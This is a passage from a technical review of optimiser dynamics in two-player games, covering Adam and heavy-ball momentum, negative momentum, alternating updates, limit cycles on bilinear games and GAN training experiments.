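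A related difficulty arises in minimisation, where Cattaneo and colleagues doubted that a smooth equation could describe the spiking loss that occurs when ρ is much larger than β. They also point out that when ε is very small, their proof does not rule out that the theory is accurate only at impractically small learning rates. The argument for games assumes a negligible ε too.

Mini-batch noise could reverse the effect, as Cattaneo and Shigida found for one loss. If the same happened in a strongly coupled game, a larger ρ would increase the gradients at small batch sizes, contrary to what Feng and colleagues claim. But Cattaneo and Shigida's calculation covers only minimisation, and a game might respond differently to noise. The values of K in the table apply to exact gradients.

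### Heavy-ball momentum

Feng, Fujii and colleagues had made a similar argument a year earlier for momentum without Adam's denominator. With simultaneous updates, x descends and y ascends on

```
f/(1−β) + [ h(1+β) / 4(1−β)³ ] ( ‖∇x f‖² − ‖∇y f‖² )
```

The coefficient in square brackets is positive for every β between −1 and 1, so in this case the opponent does raise the gradient norm. A smaller β weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Relative to the main term, the correction is 190 times as strong at β = 0.9 as at β = 0, and 0.22 times as strong at β = −0.5.

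In the quadratic game, the sum of squared gradients, S = p² + q², obeys

```
dS/dt = −(2/(1−β)) [ a − (h/2) · (1+β)/(1−β)² · (b² − a²) ] S
```

The gradients shrink exactly when the step size is below the heavy-ball equation's limit for local convergence. S is also proportional to the squared distance from the equilibrium, so in this game the gradients are smaller exactly when the distance is smaller. For heavy-ball momentum, one coefficient controls both local stability and gradient size far from the equilibrium. In Adam, r controls local stability and K controls gradient size far from the equilibrium, so ρ can affect the path from far away without changing the local limit on the step size.

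Feng, Fujii and colleagues tested the prediction on two functions of two variables. They measured the average slope of each path, defined as the integral of ‖∇x f‖² + ‖∇y f‖² along the path divided by the path's length. On both functions, a smaller β gave a lower average slope.

The first function is f(x, y) = −xy² with x ≥ 0. Every point with y = 0 is an equilibrium, and the slopes near this line are gentler where x is smaller. The plain flow conserves E = 2x² + y², so it reaches the line at x = √(E/2). One step of GDA multiplies E by exactly 1 + 2h²y², which moves the end point towards larger x and steeper slopes. Momentum multiplies this growth by about (1+β)/(1−β)², so with a smaller β the path ends where the slopes are gentler. Every path converges and β affects only which equilibrium it reaches, so the differences in gradient size here are not differences in convergence. The coupling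 does not dominate everywhere, because the pull exceeds the rotation near the line, where |y| is less than about 0.71x. Feng, Fujii and colleagues claim only that their assumption holds on most parts of the paths.

The second function is

```
f(x, y) = 3x(4y − 0.45) + g(x) − g(y),   g(z) = z²/2 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6
```

The game has one equilibrium, and the heavy-ball paths in the paper's plots settle into closed cycles around it. The coupling is 12 everywhere, and each player's curvature, 1 − 6z² + 5z⁴, is below 12 in absolute value when |z| < 1.48.

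Averaging the motion over a circle gives a rough estimate of β's effect. In the plain flow, the curvature pulls the pair inward at every radius, so there is no cycle. The outward drift from finite steps can balance this pull, and at h = 0.005 and β = 0 it produces a stable cycle with a radius of about 1.3. At β = −0.5 the drift is too weak to sustain a cycle, and the pair spirals into the equilibrium. The estimates agree with the measurements in direction, since both show that a larger β gives a wider cycle and larger gradients, which are about 12 times the radius.

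### Changing the terms directly

Another way to test the implicit terms is to add explicit ones. Rosca and colleagues did this to cancel the interaction terms in GAN training. They compared their method with consensus optimisation, Mescheder and colleagues' method of penalising both players' gradient norms in both losses.

Consensus optimisation could improve on plain training, but only with a well-chosen penalty strength. Rosca and colleagues then set the penalties from the step size so that they cancelled the interaction terms and doubled the self terms. This could also improve training, but it did worse than cancelling the interaction terms alone. These results support the focus on the opponent's effect and suggest that penalising large gradients more strongly does not always train a better GAN. Cancelling the interaction terms alone did not help at every learning rate, but it did give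 a gain in a comparison of the best runs across a range of rates.

The direction of the opponent's effect depends on the game being zero-sum. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, extend the analysis of plain gradient steps to games in which each player has its own loss. For each player, the interaction term favours a smaller dot product between the gradient of the player's own loss with respect to the opponent's parameters and the gradient that the opponent used for its last step. In a zero-sum game these gradients are almost exact opposites, so their dot product is close to minus the squared norm of the opponent's gradient, and making the dot product smaller raises that norm. If the players minimise the same loss, the two gradients nearly coincide and the same term lowers the norm.

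GANs with the non-saturating generator loss fall between these cases. For each generated sample, the two losses still push the generator in opposite directions, but with different weights. The weight is 1/(1−D) in the discriminator's loss and 1/D in the generator's, where D is the discriminator's output for that sample. Summed over a batch, the two gradients need not be exact opposites, so the interaction term no longer simply raises the generator's gradient norm. Rosca and Deisenroth conclude that the effect must be worked out from each game's structure, and they leave its size in real training to future experiments.

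## Does Adam converge when the game is pure rotation?

In a bilinear game, f(x, y) = xᵀAy, a is 0 for every eigenvalue of the Jacobian. Feng and colleagues conclude that simultaneous Adam-DA always diverges on such games, for any β, ρ, ε and h. The equilibrium does repel the players, but their distance from it need not grow without limit. In simulations of f = xy, Adam ends up circling the equilibrium at a distance that depends on its settings.

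### Why no step size works

The limit on the step size near an equilibrium is 2√ε·ar/(a² + b²r²), which is zero when a = 0. The theorem behind this limit assumes some curvature, so it does not formally cover bilinear games. The recurrence in its proof does. For an eigenvalue ib, the roots μ satisfy

```
μ² − (1 + β + isb) μ + β = 0,     s = h(1−β)/√ε
```

At h = 0 the roots are 1 and β. For small h, the root that starts at 1 moves outside the unit circle:

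```
|μ|² ≈ 1 + r h² b² / ε
```

The root outside the unit circle can return only by crossing the circle at some μ = e^(iθ). Dividing the equation by μ gives μ + β/μ = 1 + β + isb. At a crossing, the real part of the left side is (1 + β)cos θ, so cos θ = 1 and μ = 1. The left side is then real, but the right side has imaginary part sb, which is impossible unless b = 0. So when b ≠ 0, one root stays outside the circle at every step size.

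When β = 0, the formula for |μ|² is exact and gives the growth of GDA with step size h/√ε. With h = 2×10⁻⁴, ε = 10⁻⁸ and b = 1, the distance from the equilibrium more than doubles at every step while the gradients are well below √ε.

A larger matrix A produces no new behavior near the equilibrium. All the denominators are close to √ε there, so a change of coordinates splits the game into independent copies of b·xy, one for each nonzero singular value b of A.

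### GDA and multiplicative weights

Simultaneous GDA fails on the same games. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that, in every bilinear game with a nonzero matrix, the players stay some positive distance from the solution if the step sizes are constant, never negative, or always equal for the two players. As the title suggests, schedules with some negative step sizes can avoid this.

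Multiplicative weights is a learning rule for games with a finite list of actions, where the expected payoff is again xᵀAy. Each player keeps a probability for every action, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that when the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the players move away from it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

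Probabilities are bounded, so this motion cannot continue to infinity. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proves that at any constant step size the players approach the boundary, where some probabilities vanish. The continuous-time version of multiplicative weights instead keeps returning close to its starting point. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that in almost all zero-sum games the players do not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, though its theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors.

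In GDA and multiplicative weights, finite steps push the players away from the equilibrium at every distance. In Adam-DA, finite steps also push the players away when they are close to the equilibrium, but the denominators can reverse this effect further out.

### Far from the equilibrium

For f = xy the gradients are y and x, so the quadratic-game formula for gradient size also describes distance. With a = 0, b = 1 and negligible ε, it becomes

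```
d(|x| + |y|)/dt = (hK/2) ( 1/|x| + 1/|y| )
```

The orbit shrinks when K is negative, which happens when ρ is larger than β, and keeps growing when β is larger than ρ. The same holds for every bilinear game, with the total gradient size ‖∇x f‖₁ + ‖∇y f‖₁ in place of |x| + |y|. The terms that enlarge gradients when K is negative all come from a player's own curvature, which is zero in these games.

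McWilliams and Gemp (2019), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Adam on Cycles*, attributed this to the lag in Adam's two averages, with old gradients in the numerator pushing the players outward and old squared gradients in the denominator pulling them inward.

The inward pull varies along the orbit. Where the two old squared gradients are equal, dividing by them leaves the direction unchanged, so Adam briefly moves outward, as GDA does. McWilliams and Gemp conclude that the memory of v should cover a fixed angle of the orbit. As the orbit shrinks, a turn takes fewer steps, so they suggest lowering ρ towards the end of training.

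The formula holds only when a full turn takes many more steps than v averages over, so at h = 2×10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.999, c = |x| + |y| must be well above 0.05. It also fails near the axes, where one gradient changes sign.

When β = ρ = 0, K is zero and the equation predicts a closed orbit, but the algorithm's orbit grows without limit. Each step moves each player by exactly h, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Between axes, c = |x| + |y| stays constant, but each axis crossing overshoots, and the four overshoots in one turn add exactly 4h to c. The growth slows as the orbit gets larger, with c² increasing by about 2h² per step. Without memory in the denominator, nothing counteracts this effect of the finite steps.

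### Simulations of the game xy

McWilliams and Gemp ran Adam on f = xy for 100,000 steps with ρ = 0.999 and values of β from 0 to 0.9. Adam never reached the equilibrium. It appeared to settle into a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts nearby paths, and the cycle was wider for larger β.

They then fixed β at 0 and varied ρ. The final distance from the equilibrium fell as ρ rose from 0 to about 0.642, then increased sharply. At ρ = 0.999 they again saw a limit cycle.

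The result for β agrees with Feng and colleagues' argument about gradient size, but the result for ρ does not. In this game, smaller gradients mean a smaller distance from the equilibrium, yet increasing ρ above 0.642 left the players further from it. The formula for |x| + |y| cannot explain this, because on the cycle the memory of v is no longer short compared with the time taken by one turn.

### How wide the cycle is

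A different approximation works when the memory is long. Let d be the distance from the equilibrium. Over a turn, each squared gradient swings between 0 and d², so both denominators settle near d/√2. Adam-DA then behaves like GDA with averaged momentum and a step size of √2·h/d, which pushes the players outward. Each denominator also still rises and falls slightly during a turn, and it does so late. Averaged over a turn, this ripple pulls the players inward. The two effects on d² are

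```
outward, per step:   2 r h²
inward, per step:    (1 − ρ) d² / 4
```

The inward pull is stronger when d is larger, so the orbit settles where the two are equal:

```
d ≈ h √( 8r / (1−ρ) )
```

| β | ρ | Radius divided by h | Radius at h = 2×10⁻⁴ | Steps per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 28 | 0.006 | 130 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 89 | 0.018 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 155 | 0.031 | 690 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 390 | 0.078 | 1,700 |

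This rough estimate applies only when 1/(1−ρ) is much larger than r. It agrees in direction with the simulations for β, and for ρ above 0.642. At ρ = 0.999, lowering β from 0.9 to 0 narrows the cycle by a factor of more than four but hardly changes K.

A larger ρ brings the players toward the equilibrium faster from far away but then leaves them on a wider cycle, because the denominators hardly vary during each rotation and the inward pull is weak. An average over a whole run, like those Feng and colleagues plot for GANs, combines the two phases.

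The radius is proportional to h, so reducing the step size during training should shrink the cycle, but not to zero. At very small h the memory is again short compared with a turn, and the equation for Adam-DA applies even close to the equilibrium. There the outward drift from r balances the inward pull from the ρ part of K at

```
d ≈ 2 √( ε r (1−ρ)/(1+ρ) )
```

At β = 0, ρ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this is about 4.5×10⁻⁶. The players never converge exactly, so the corollary still holds, but the remaining distance is tiny.

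### Noisy gradients

McWilliams and Gemp also added noise to the gradients and averaged the final distance over 1,000 trials. β mattered less, although a low β was still best. The estimate above suggests that this is because random noise pushes the players outward whatever β is, and noise in the denominators weakens the inward pull. With a noise level of 0.1 on each gradient, h = 2×10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.999, the estimated radius is about 0.05 at β = 0 and 0.08 at β = 0.9, a ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.4.

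Jeong and Otsuka (2026), in *Breaking the Stochasticity Barrier*, ran stochastic GDA and Adam on a noisy version of xy. GDA diverged quickly, and Adam settled into a limit cycle, as in the 2019 simulations. They attribute GDA's divergence mainly to noise, but GDA also diverges on xy with exact gradients.

The paper's own method spiralled into the equilibrium. It uses a gradient estimate whose noise shrinks as the players slow down, and it checks its step size at every step. The theorem for this method requires some pull toward the equilibrium, which xy lacks, so the evidence that it converges on xy is experimental.

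Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, tested a larger game with 100 parameters per player. The function is an average of 100 terms, each of which couples one parameter of x with one of y and adds random linear terms, so the gradient of one term is generally not zero even at the equilibrium. Adam failed to converge at batch sizes of 1, 16 and 64. The extragradient method also failed, with and without Adam's scaling. A version of extragradient with reduced noise and their own method, lookahead, both converged.

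Lookahead takes k ordinary steps and then moves only a fraction α of the way from the old point to the new one. On a circular path the line between two points lies inside the circle, so the players end up closer to the equilibrium. With two GDA steps of size h on xy, the squared distance changes by the factor

```
(1 − αh²)² + 4α²h²
```

which is below 1 when α < 2/(4 + h²). At h = 0.1, any α up to about 0.499 works.

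### Cycling and divergence

Feng and colleagues contrast their corollary with minimisation, where well-chosen parameters can always bring Adam to a neighbourhood of a local minimum. This comparison requires exact convergence in games but only approximate convergence in minimisation. On xy, Adam-DA with ρ well above β also ends up in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which shrinks as h does, while GDA spirals out to infinity. The contrast does hold if both cases require exact convergence, because Adam converges from nearby points in minimisation if h is small enough but does not converge on a bilinear game at any h.

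Adam can also cycle when it minimises a single loss. *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer* (2022) shows that on the loss cw²/2, for any step size and any β and ρ between 0 and 1, there are cycles in which the parameter alternates between two values. Numerical evidence suggests that these cycles repel nearby paths when β and ρ are close to 1 and attract them when both are close to 0. Minimisation runs at the usual settings are therefore unlikely to end in such a cycle, whereas on xy the cycle attracts the players at ρ = 0.999.

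If the iterates stay in a bounded cycle, their average can also converge to the equilibrium. Gidel and colleagues (2018) prove that when simultaneous GDA is run on xy, even the average of the iterates diverges, because the spiral grows exponentially. With alternating updates, the iterates stay bounded and their average converges to the equilibrium. Adam's average should also approach the equilibrium over many turns, because the game looks the same after a quarter turn, so the cycle should be centred there.

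Other games have cycles that smaller steps cannot remove. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020) adds an arbitrarily small function of y to xy and obtains cycles that trap many methods able to solve xy itself. Those methods use step sizes that shrink over time, so finite steps do not cause the cycles.

With the usual ε, curvature generally removes Adam's cycle only at very small step sizes. At ordinary step sizes, the pull from curvature outweighs the ripple in the denominators once a/b exceeds roughly √(r(1−ρ))/4. At ρ = 0.999, this threshold is 0.008 for β = 0 and 0.034 for β = 0.9. Below the threshold, the game behaves much like pure rotation, and the radius estimated above applies. Above it, the width of the orbit depends mainly on a, b, β and h, and ρ has little effect.

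## Is negative momentum the remedy, and does it matter that players take turns?

On the game xy, Adam with simultaneous updates circles the equilibrium because finite steps and old gradients push the players outward. A negative β could counter this push by offsetting the old gradients, and alternating updates could counter it by letting the second player respond to the first player's latest move. Gidel et al. (2019) showed that heavy-ball momentum converges on a bilinear game when both changes are made, but not with either one alone. Heavy-ball momentum lacks Adam's denominator, so applying this result to Adam takes a further argument.

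### Bilinear games

As before, a bilinear game splits into copies of b·xy, one for each nonzero singular value b of A. When both players use the same h and β, the solutions are combinations of powers μⁿ. Gidel and colleagues derive the equation for μ under each update order:

```
simultaneous:  (μ − 1)² (μ − β)² + h²b² μ² = 0
alternating:   (μ − 1)² (μ − β)² + h²b² μ³ = 0
```

The two equations differ by a single power of μ.

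For simultaneous updates, they prove divergence when β is at least −1/16. Below that they rely on a numerical map, in which the largest root always has magnitude above 1. The root argument that showed Adam-DA diverging near a bilinear equilibrium closes this gap, because heavy-ball momentum has the same recurrence. It gives divergence for every β between −1 and 1 and every h. (For nonzero β, the growth rates in their theorem cannot hold at small steps, since they stay above 1 even as h goes to zero and the players stop moving. The squared distance actually grows by a factor of about 1 + h²b²(1+β)/(1−β)³ per step.)

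For alternating updates, they prove that the players converge exponentially when one uses β = −1/2, the other uses no momentum, and h is at most 1/b for the largest b. If neither uses momentum, the players stay at a bounded distance from the equilibrium. Based on numerical experiments, they conjecture that the players diverge with positive momentum.

A short calculation settles the case in which both players use the same β. Put μ = e^(iθ) and s = sin(θ/2) in the alternating equation, take the square root, and compare real and imaginary parts. A root on the unit circle must satisfy

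```
2(1 + β) s = hb    and either    2(1 − β) s = hb    or    s = 1
```

If β is not zero, the first two equations contradict each other. A root can then cross the circle only at s = 1, where μ = −1 and hb = 2(1 + β). At small h, the roots near 1 satisfy

```
|μ|² ≈ 1 + 2β h²b² / (1 − β)³
```

For positive β, both of these roots start outside the circle. One enters at μ = −1 when hb passes 2(1 + β), but the other stays outside, so the players diverge at every step size, as Gidel and colleagues conjectured. For negative β, both roots start inside, and the players converge exactly when hb is below 2(1 + β) for the largest b, which matches the region of convergence on the numerical map.

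### Why taking turns helps

With simultaneous updates, each player moves along a gradient that is effectively β/(1−β) + 1/2 steps old, where the 1/2 accounts for the finite step size. This age is positive for every β above −1, so the players always drift outward.

When x moves first, its gradient is still this old. But y's gradient is computed after x has moved, so its effective age is one step less, or β/(1−β) − 1/2. Both ages contribute equally over a full rotation, and the half steps cancel in their sum, 2β/(1−β). The players therefore drift outward if β is positive and inward if it is negative. At hb = 0.1 and β = −0.5, the squared distance grows by about 0.15 per cent per step with simultaneous updates and shrinks by about 0.3 per cent with alternating ones.

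The ages also explain a threshold in the differential equation that Feng, Fujii and colleagues derived for alternating heavy-ball momentum in 2025. The equation for x is the same as with simultaneous updates. For y it becomes

```
dy/dt = ∇y f / (1−β)  −  [ h(1+β) / 4(1−β)³ ] ∇y‖∇y f‖²
                      +  [ h(3β−1) / 4(1−β)³ ] ∇y‖∇x f‖²
```

The last term describes how y's steps affect the size of x's gradient. With simultaneous updates, its coefficient is h(1+β)/4(1−β)³, which is always positive, so y tends to enlarge x's gradient. With alternating updates, the coefficient changes sign at β = 1/3, where the effective age of y's gradient is zero. Below 1/3, y tends to shrink x's gradient.

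Convergence on a bilinear game needs β below 0, not just below 1/3, because x still tends to enlarge y's gradient. The coefficients for y and x are proportional to 3β − 1 and 1 + β, which sum to 4β. When β is between 0 and 1/3, this sum is positive, so y's inward effect is too weak to offset x's outward one.

Feng, Fujii and colleagues claim that a smaller β tends to lead towards regions with smaller gradients, and that alternating updates strengthen this effect. On their two test functions, the alternating algorithm had a lower average slope than the simultaneous one at the same β.

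They also compare the speed of local convergence at the same h and β. The eigenvalue with the largest real part limits this speed, and they prove that alternation lowers that real part by hσ²/(1−β)², up to errors of order h² and hα, where σ is a singular value of the coupling matrix and α scales the players' own curvature. The theorem requires both players to have the same number of parameters, and the coupling matrix to have full rank and distinct singular values. The errors are negligible only if h and α are small, and the paper gives an example in which the advantage disappears when they are not.

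The coefficient in the theorem appears to be twice as large as it should be. On xy with β = 0, the equations for alternating updates are dx/dt = −y + (h/2)x and dy/dt = x − (h/2)y, and the real part of their eigenvalues is zero to order h. For simultaneous updates the real part is h/2, so the gap between the two is h/2. A gap of h would make alternating GDA converge on xy, but its iterates only circle the equilibrium. Correcting the coefficient halves the predicted gain from alternating but doesn't change its direction.

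### How fast is negative momentum?

Much of the debate about negative momentum concerns how fast it converges on strongly convex-concave games, where f curves upward in x and downward in y by at least a fixed positive amount everywhere. The condition number κ is L, the largest rate at which the gradients change, divided by this minimum curvature.

For simultaneous GDA, the hardest eigenvalue has a equal to the minimum curvature and a² + b² = L². At the best step size, each step multiplies the squared distance by b²/(a² + b²) = 1 − 1/κ², so the method needs on the order of κ² steps.

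In *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang and Wang (2021) worked out how fast momentum can converge near an equilibrium when the players update simultaneously. After t steps of a gradient method on a quadratic game, the error is a polynomial of degree t in the Jacobian, applied to the initial error. The method is fast if this polynomial is small at every eigenvalue the Jacobian might have. In the long run, momentum produces rescaled Chebyshev polynomials, which are the best choice when the eigenvalues fill an ellipse in the complex plane.

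The best β is positive if the ellipse is wider along the real axis, zero if it is a circle, and negative if it is taller along the imaginary axis. In minimisation all the eigenvalues are real, so the best β is positive. In a strongly convex-concave game, the eigenvalues can lie anywhere in a disc of radius L where the real part is at least the minimum curvature. This region is nearly a half-disc, which is taller than it is wide.

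To compute the rate, Zhang and Wang enclosed this region between a triangle and a rectangle. For both shapes, the best β was negative and the number of steps was of order κ^1.5. Negative momentum therefore improves on simultaneous GDA, but extragradient and optimistic methods need only order κ steps, and no method that uses only gradients can do better in general. At κ = 100, ignoring constant factors, simultaneous GDA takes 10,000 steps, negative momentum 1,000, and extragradient and optimistic methods 100. In a quadratic game with 100 parameters per player and κ = 100, tuned negative momentum was faster than tuned GDA but slower than tuned optimistic GDA.

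This lower bound applies only to simultaneous updates. Taking turns removes much of the disadvantage, even without momentum. Zhang and colleagues show that alternating GDA needs only on the order of κ steps near the equilibrium. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) prove in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that it is also faster than simultaneous GDA from any starting point. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, optimism helped only the simultaneous algorithms.

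With negative momentum, alternating GDA converges on games without strong curvature, where it may otherwise only circle. In their April 2026 paper, Shugart and colleagues prove this for every smooth convex-concave game that has a solution and no constraints on x or y. They analyse alternating heavy-ball momentum with exact gradients, β = −1/2 and h = 1/(5L). After T steps, the average squared gradient norm along the path is at most 300L²/T times the initial squared distance from the solution. This result gives no rate for the last point.

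For strongly convex-concave games, the same settings reduce the squared distance to at most 6(1 − 1/(5κ))^T times its initial value. This order-κ rate matches that of extragradient and optimistic methods. Zhang and Wang's claim that negative momentum is suboptimal therefore depends on the players moving at the same time.

The proof uses a weighted combination of squared positions, gradients and latest moves that decreases at every step. Proofs for games often use only monotonicity, a property of the combined gradient that treats the two players alike. Shugart and colleagues instead use convexity in x and concavity in y separately, and apply them at mixed points such as (xₙ, yₙ₊₁), which the algorithm never visits. This lets the proof account for the order of moves.

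In their example game with a = 0.01 and b close to 1, the alternating settings reduce the distance by about 0.7 per cent per step, according to the recurrence, while the recommended simultaneous settings reduce it by 0.045 per cent. Alternating GDA without momentum reaches almost 2 per cent when h is just below 2, so negative momentum is not the fastest choice for alternating updates in this quadratic game. However, Shugart and colleagues did not tune their settings for speed.

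The table summarises the orders for strongly convex-concave games and the behaviour on bilinear ones, with suitable step sizes.

| Method | Updates | Steps needed | Bilinear games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | simultaneous | κ² | diverges |
| GDA | alternating | κ, near the equilibrium | circles |
| Negative momentum | simultaneous | κ^1.5 | diverges |
| Negative momentum | alternating | κ | converges |
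| Extragradient | simultaneous | κ | converges |
| Optimistic GDA | simultaneous | κ | converges |

### Looking ahead instead of turning back

The extragradient method counters rotation by taking a trial step and updating with the gradient computed there. This gradient is one step ahead, so its age is −1. The finite step adds 1/2, which gives an effective age of −1/2, compared with +1/2 for GDA. Extragradient therefore pulls the players inward about as strongly as GDA pushes them outward. On b·xy with equal trial and real steps, it multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h²b² + h⁴b⁴, which is below 1 when hb is below 1. It needs two gradient computations per step.

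Optimistic GDA gets nearly the same effect with one gradient per step by extrapolating from the last two gradients. It replaces F(zₙ), where F is the velocity of GDA, with 2F(zₙ) − F(zₙ₋₁). The average age of this combination is also −1, so the players spiral inward on b·xy if hb is below about 0.58. Zhang and Wang complain that some researchers call this method "negative momentum". Both methods give the previous gradient a negative weight, but with simultaneous updates, negative momentum cannot bring the average age below −1/2. It can therefore at most cancel the outward drift, whereas optimism reverses it.

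Optimistic Adam applies the same extrapolation to Adam's steps: each update is twice the current Adam step minus the previous one. The documentation of Optax, an optimiser library, describes it as a remedy for limit cycles in GAN training. Near an equilibrium, where the denominators are constant, the extrapolation makes the gradients one step newer, so their effective age is β/(1−β) − 1/2. This is negative only if β is below 1/3. At β = 0.9 it is still 8.5 steps, so Optimistic Adam with simultaneous updates would still drift outward on a bilinear game. In GAN training, Feng and colleagues found that the optimistic method did better than Adam with zero or positive β, but no better than Adam with negative β.

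Complex momentum instead lets β be a complex number and moves the players by the real part of the running average. A gradient from k steps ago then has a weight proportional to the real part of βᵏ, which can alternate between positive and negative over several steps. With β = 0.9i, where i is the imaginary unit, the weights of successive gradients are proportional to 1, 0, −0.81, 0, 0.66, 0, −0.53 and so on. The gradient from two steps ago has the largest negative weight, and the average age is about −0.9. This is below −1/2, so the players converge on a bilinear game with simultaneous updates if h is small enough. A purely imaginary β must have a magnitude above about 0.58 for this to happen. The method needs only one gradient per step, but it stores two numbers per parameter for the running average instead of one.

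### Adam with alternating updates

All of Feng and colleagues' theorems about Adam-DA are for simultaneous updates, but practitioners usually train a GAN's two networks in turns. There appears to be no published analysis of Adam with alternating updates. *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms in Non-convex Non-concave Min-max Optimization* (2021) proves a related result for extragradient steps combined with AMSGrad, a version of Adam whose denominator can never decrease.

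Near an equilibrium, the heavy-ball results fill part of the gap. Adam's denominators settle at √ε there, so alternating Adam becomes alternating heavy-ball momentum with a step size of h(1−β)/√ε. On a bilinear game it therefore converges from nearby points when β is negative and

```
h < 2r√ε / b
```

for the largest singular value b. Feng and colleagues' corollary that Adam-DA diverges on every bilinear game thus depends on the order of updates. The step size still has to be very small: with β = −0.5, ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the root and b = 1, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁵.

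Curvature changes the picture further. For the game f = (a/2)x² + bxy − (a/2)y², repeating the unit-circle calculation with alternating updates gives

```
h < 2r√ε / (a + b)              if β ≤ a/(a + 2b)
h < √ε · a(1 − β) / (βb²)       if β > a/(a + 2b)
```

The table compares these limits with the simultaneous ones for the earlier worked case (a = 1, b = 10, √ε = 1).

| β | Simultaneous Adam-DA | Alternating Adam |
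|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00105 | 0.00111 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.0198 | 0.18 |
| −0.5 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| −0.82 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| −0.9 | 0.082 | 0.0096 |

At β = 0.9, taking turns hardly matters, because the half-step difference it makes is small compared with the gradients' average age of nine steps. At β = 0, taking turns makes the range of stable step sizes nine times wider. Lowering β widens this range only down to β = a/(a + 2b), about 0.05 here, where the largest stable step size is 2√ε/b, twice the best value for simultaneous updates. Below that β, the limit falls in proportion to r, as in minimisation. For very negative β, alternating updates are less stable than simultaneous ones.

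In this game, alternating Adam allows the widest range of step sizes with little or no momentum, and a strongly negative β is harmful. The formulas assume that both players have the same curvature, so the best β could differ in games where they don't. As with simultaneous updates, a direction with high curvature and no coupling would further limit the step size, which favours a larger β.

Farther from the equilibrium, the order of updates should matter less. When y uses the newer x, every gradient in the numerator of y's Adam update and every squared gradient in the denominator becomes one step newer. If ε is negligible, the two changes cancel in the ratio to first order in h, so K(β, ρ) stays the same. Feng and colleagues' argument about gradient size should then hold for alternating updates too, at least while gradients keep their signs and change little over the span of Adam's moving averages.

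When the memory of v covers a whole turn, the cancellation fails, because the denominators hardly change and only the numerator becomes newer. The earlier estimate for the width of Adam's cycle on xy then has r − 1 in place of r:

```
d ≈ h √( 8(r − 1) / (1 − ρ) )
```

At ρ = 0.999, this gives a radius of about 380h for β = 0.9 and about 126h for β = 0.5, compared with 390h and 155h for simultaneous updates. At β = 0, the estimated outward drift is zero, so any remaining cycle should be much narrower than the 89h estimated for simultaneous updates.

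## Do GAN experiments show the reversal?

In GAN training, a smaller β and a larger ρ go with smaller gradients and better images, as Feng and colleagues predict. Most of the gain from lowering β comes between 0.5 and 0, and negative values add little. It is less clear that competition between the two networks causes this pattern, because mini-batch noise could also produce it.

### The 2026 experiments

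Most of the 2026 experiments use the 2017 Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. Its discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability and is trained to score real images higher than generated ones. A penalty in the discriminator's loss keeps the slope of the score with respect to the image close to 1. This penalty depends partly on the generated images, but the generator's loss omits it, so the game is not exactly zero-sum.

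Feng and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network (CNN) and a residual network (ResNet) on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 at 32×32 pixels and STL-10 at 64×64. Both players used a step size of 2×10⁻⁴ and batches of 64. At each step, the researchers averaged ‖∇x f‖₁ + ‖∇y f‖₁ over the run so far. In all four combinations of network and dataset, this average was lower for smaller β at ρ = 0.9 and for larger ρ at a fixed β.

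They also measured the Inception Score. It is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the images together cover many classes. These are the final scores at ρ = 0.9:

| Network and data | β = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.16 | 4.70 | 5.22 | 7.02 | 7.02 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| ResNet, STL-10 | 4.45 | 4.86 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.97 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
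| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 4.94 | 6.32 | 6.52 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 7.01 | 6.76 |
| CNN, STL-10 | 6.78 | 7.18 | 7.30 | 7.59 | 7.38 | 7.79 | 7.52 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0 raised the scores by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Lowering it below 0 changed them much less. The best negative β beat β = 0 by 0.07, 0.74, 0.26 and 0.20 points in the four rows, and the scores have ± ranges of 0.10 to 0.46. The gain is larger than the ranges of both scores only for the ResNet on STL-10 and the CNN on CIFAR-10. At β = −0.5, every score is below the best in its row, and both CNN scores are slightly below those at β = 0.

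The scores for ρ fall steadily as ρ falls:

| Network and data | ρ = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, STL-10 | 7.19 | 6.49 | 6.34 | 5.57 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 7.01 | 6.81 | 6.69 | 6.28 |
| CNN, STL-10 | 7.79 | 7.33 | 6.78 | 6.54 |

For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 7.09 at ρ = 0.9 to 6.27 at ρ = 0.3.

Feng and colleagues say these runs used β = 0, but the scores at ρ = 0.9 match the β = −0.3 column of the first table, not the β = 0 column. Three rows match exactly and the fourth to within 0.006, and the ± ranges are the same. So the runs probably used β = −0.3. This doesn't change the direction of the effect, but the experiment then measures the effect of ρ at a negative β, which few people use.

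Feng and colleagues also trained a self-attention GAN on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. A smaller β generally gave smaller gradients and a lower FID at ρ = 0.9, and so did a larger ρ at β = −0.5. They then trained 25 GANs on a grid of β and ρ values. The GANs in the corner with small β and large ρ had smaller gradients and a lower FID than those in the opposite corner.

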